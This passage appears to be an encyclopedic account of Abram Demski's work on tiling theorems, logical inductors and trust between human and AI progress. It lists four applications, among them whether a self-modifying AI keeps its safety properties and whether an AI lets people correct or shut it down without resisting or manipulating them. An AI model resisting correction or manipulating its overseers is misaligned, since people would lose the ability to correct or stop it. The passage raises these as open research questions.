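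Demski has pursued two other approaches. His *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025) credit Garrabrant with the idea of improving the theorems by letting different instances of a UDT agent communicate. According to the profile *Abram Demski* from MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, he has more recently given less priority to perfecting decision theory. He now studies agents that do update. He models human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and the progress of AI as another, and asks when one should trust the other.

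This question belongs to one of four applications that Demski and colleagues propose for tiling theorems:

- **AI to AI.** Will a system preserve its safety properties when it could change itself or its successors?
- **Agent to agent.** Does a decision theory recommend replacing itself with another? Causal decision theory does in some problems that involve predictors.
- **Human to AI.** If people build an AI in a certain way, will they have reason to wish they had built it differently?
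- **AI to human.** Will an AI let people correct it or shut it down, without resisting or manipulating them?

Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches and write that tiling theorems "have a long way to go" before they can offer significant practical advice on any of these.
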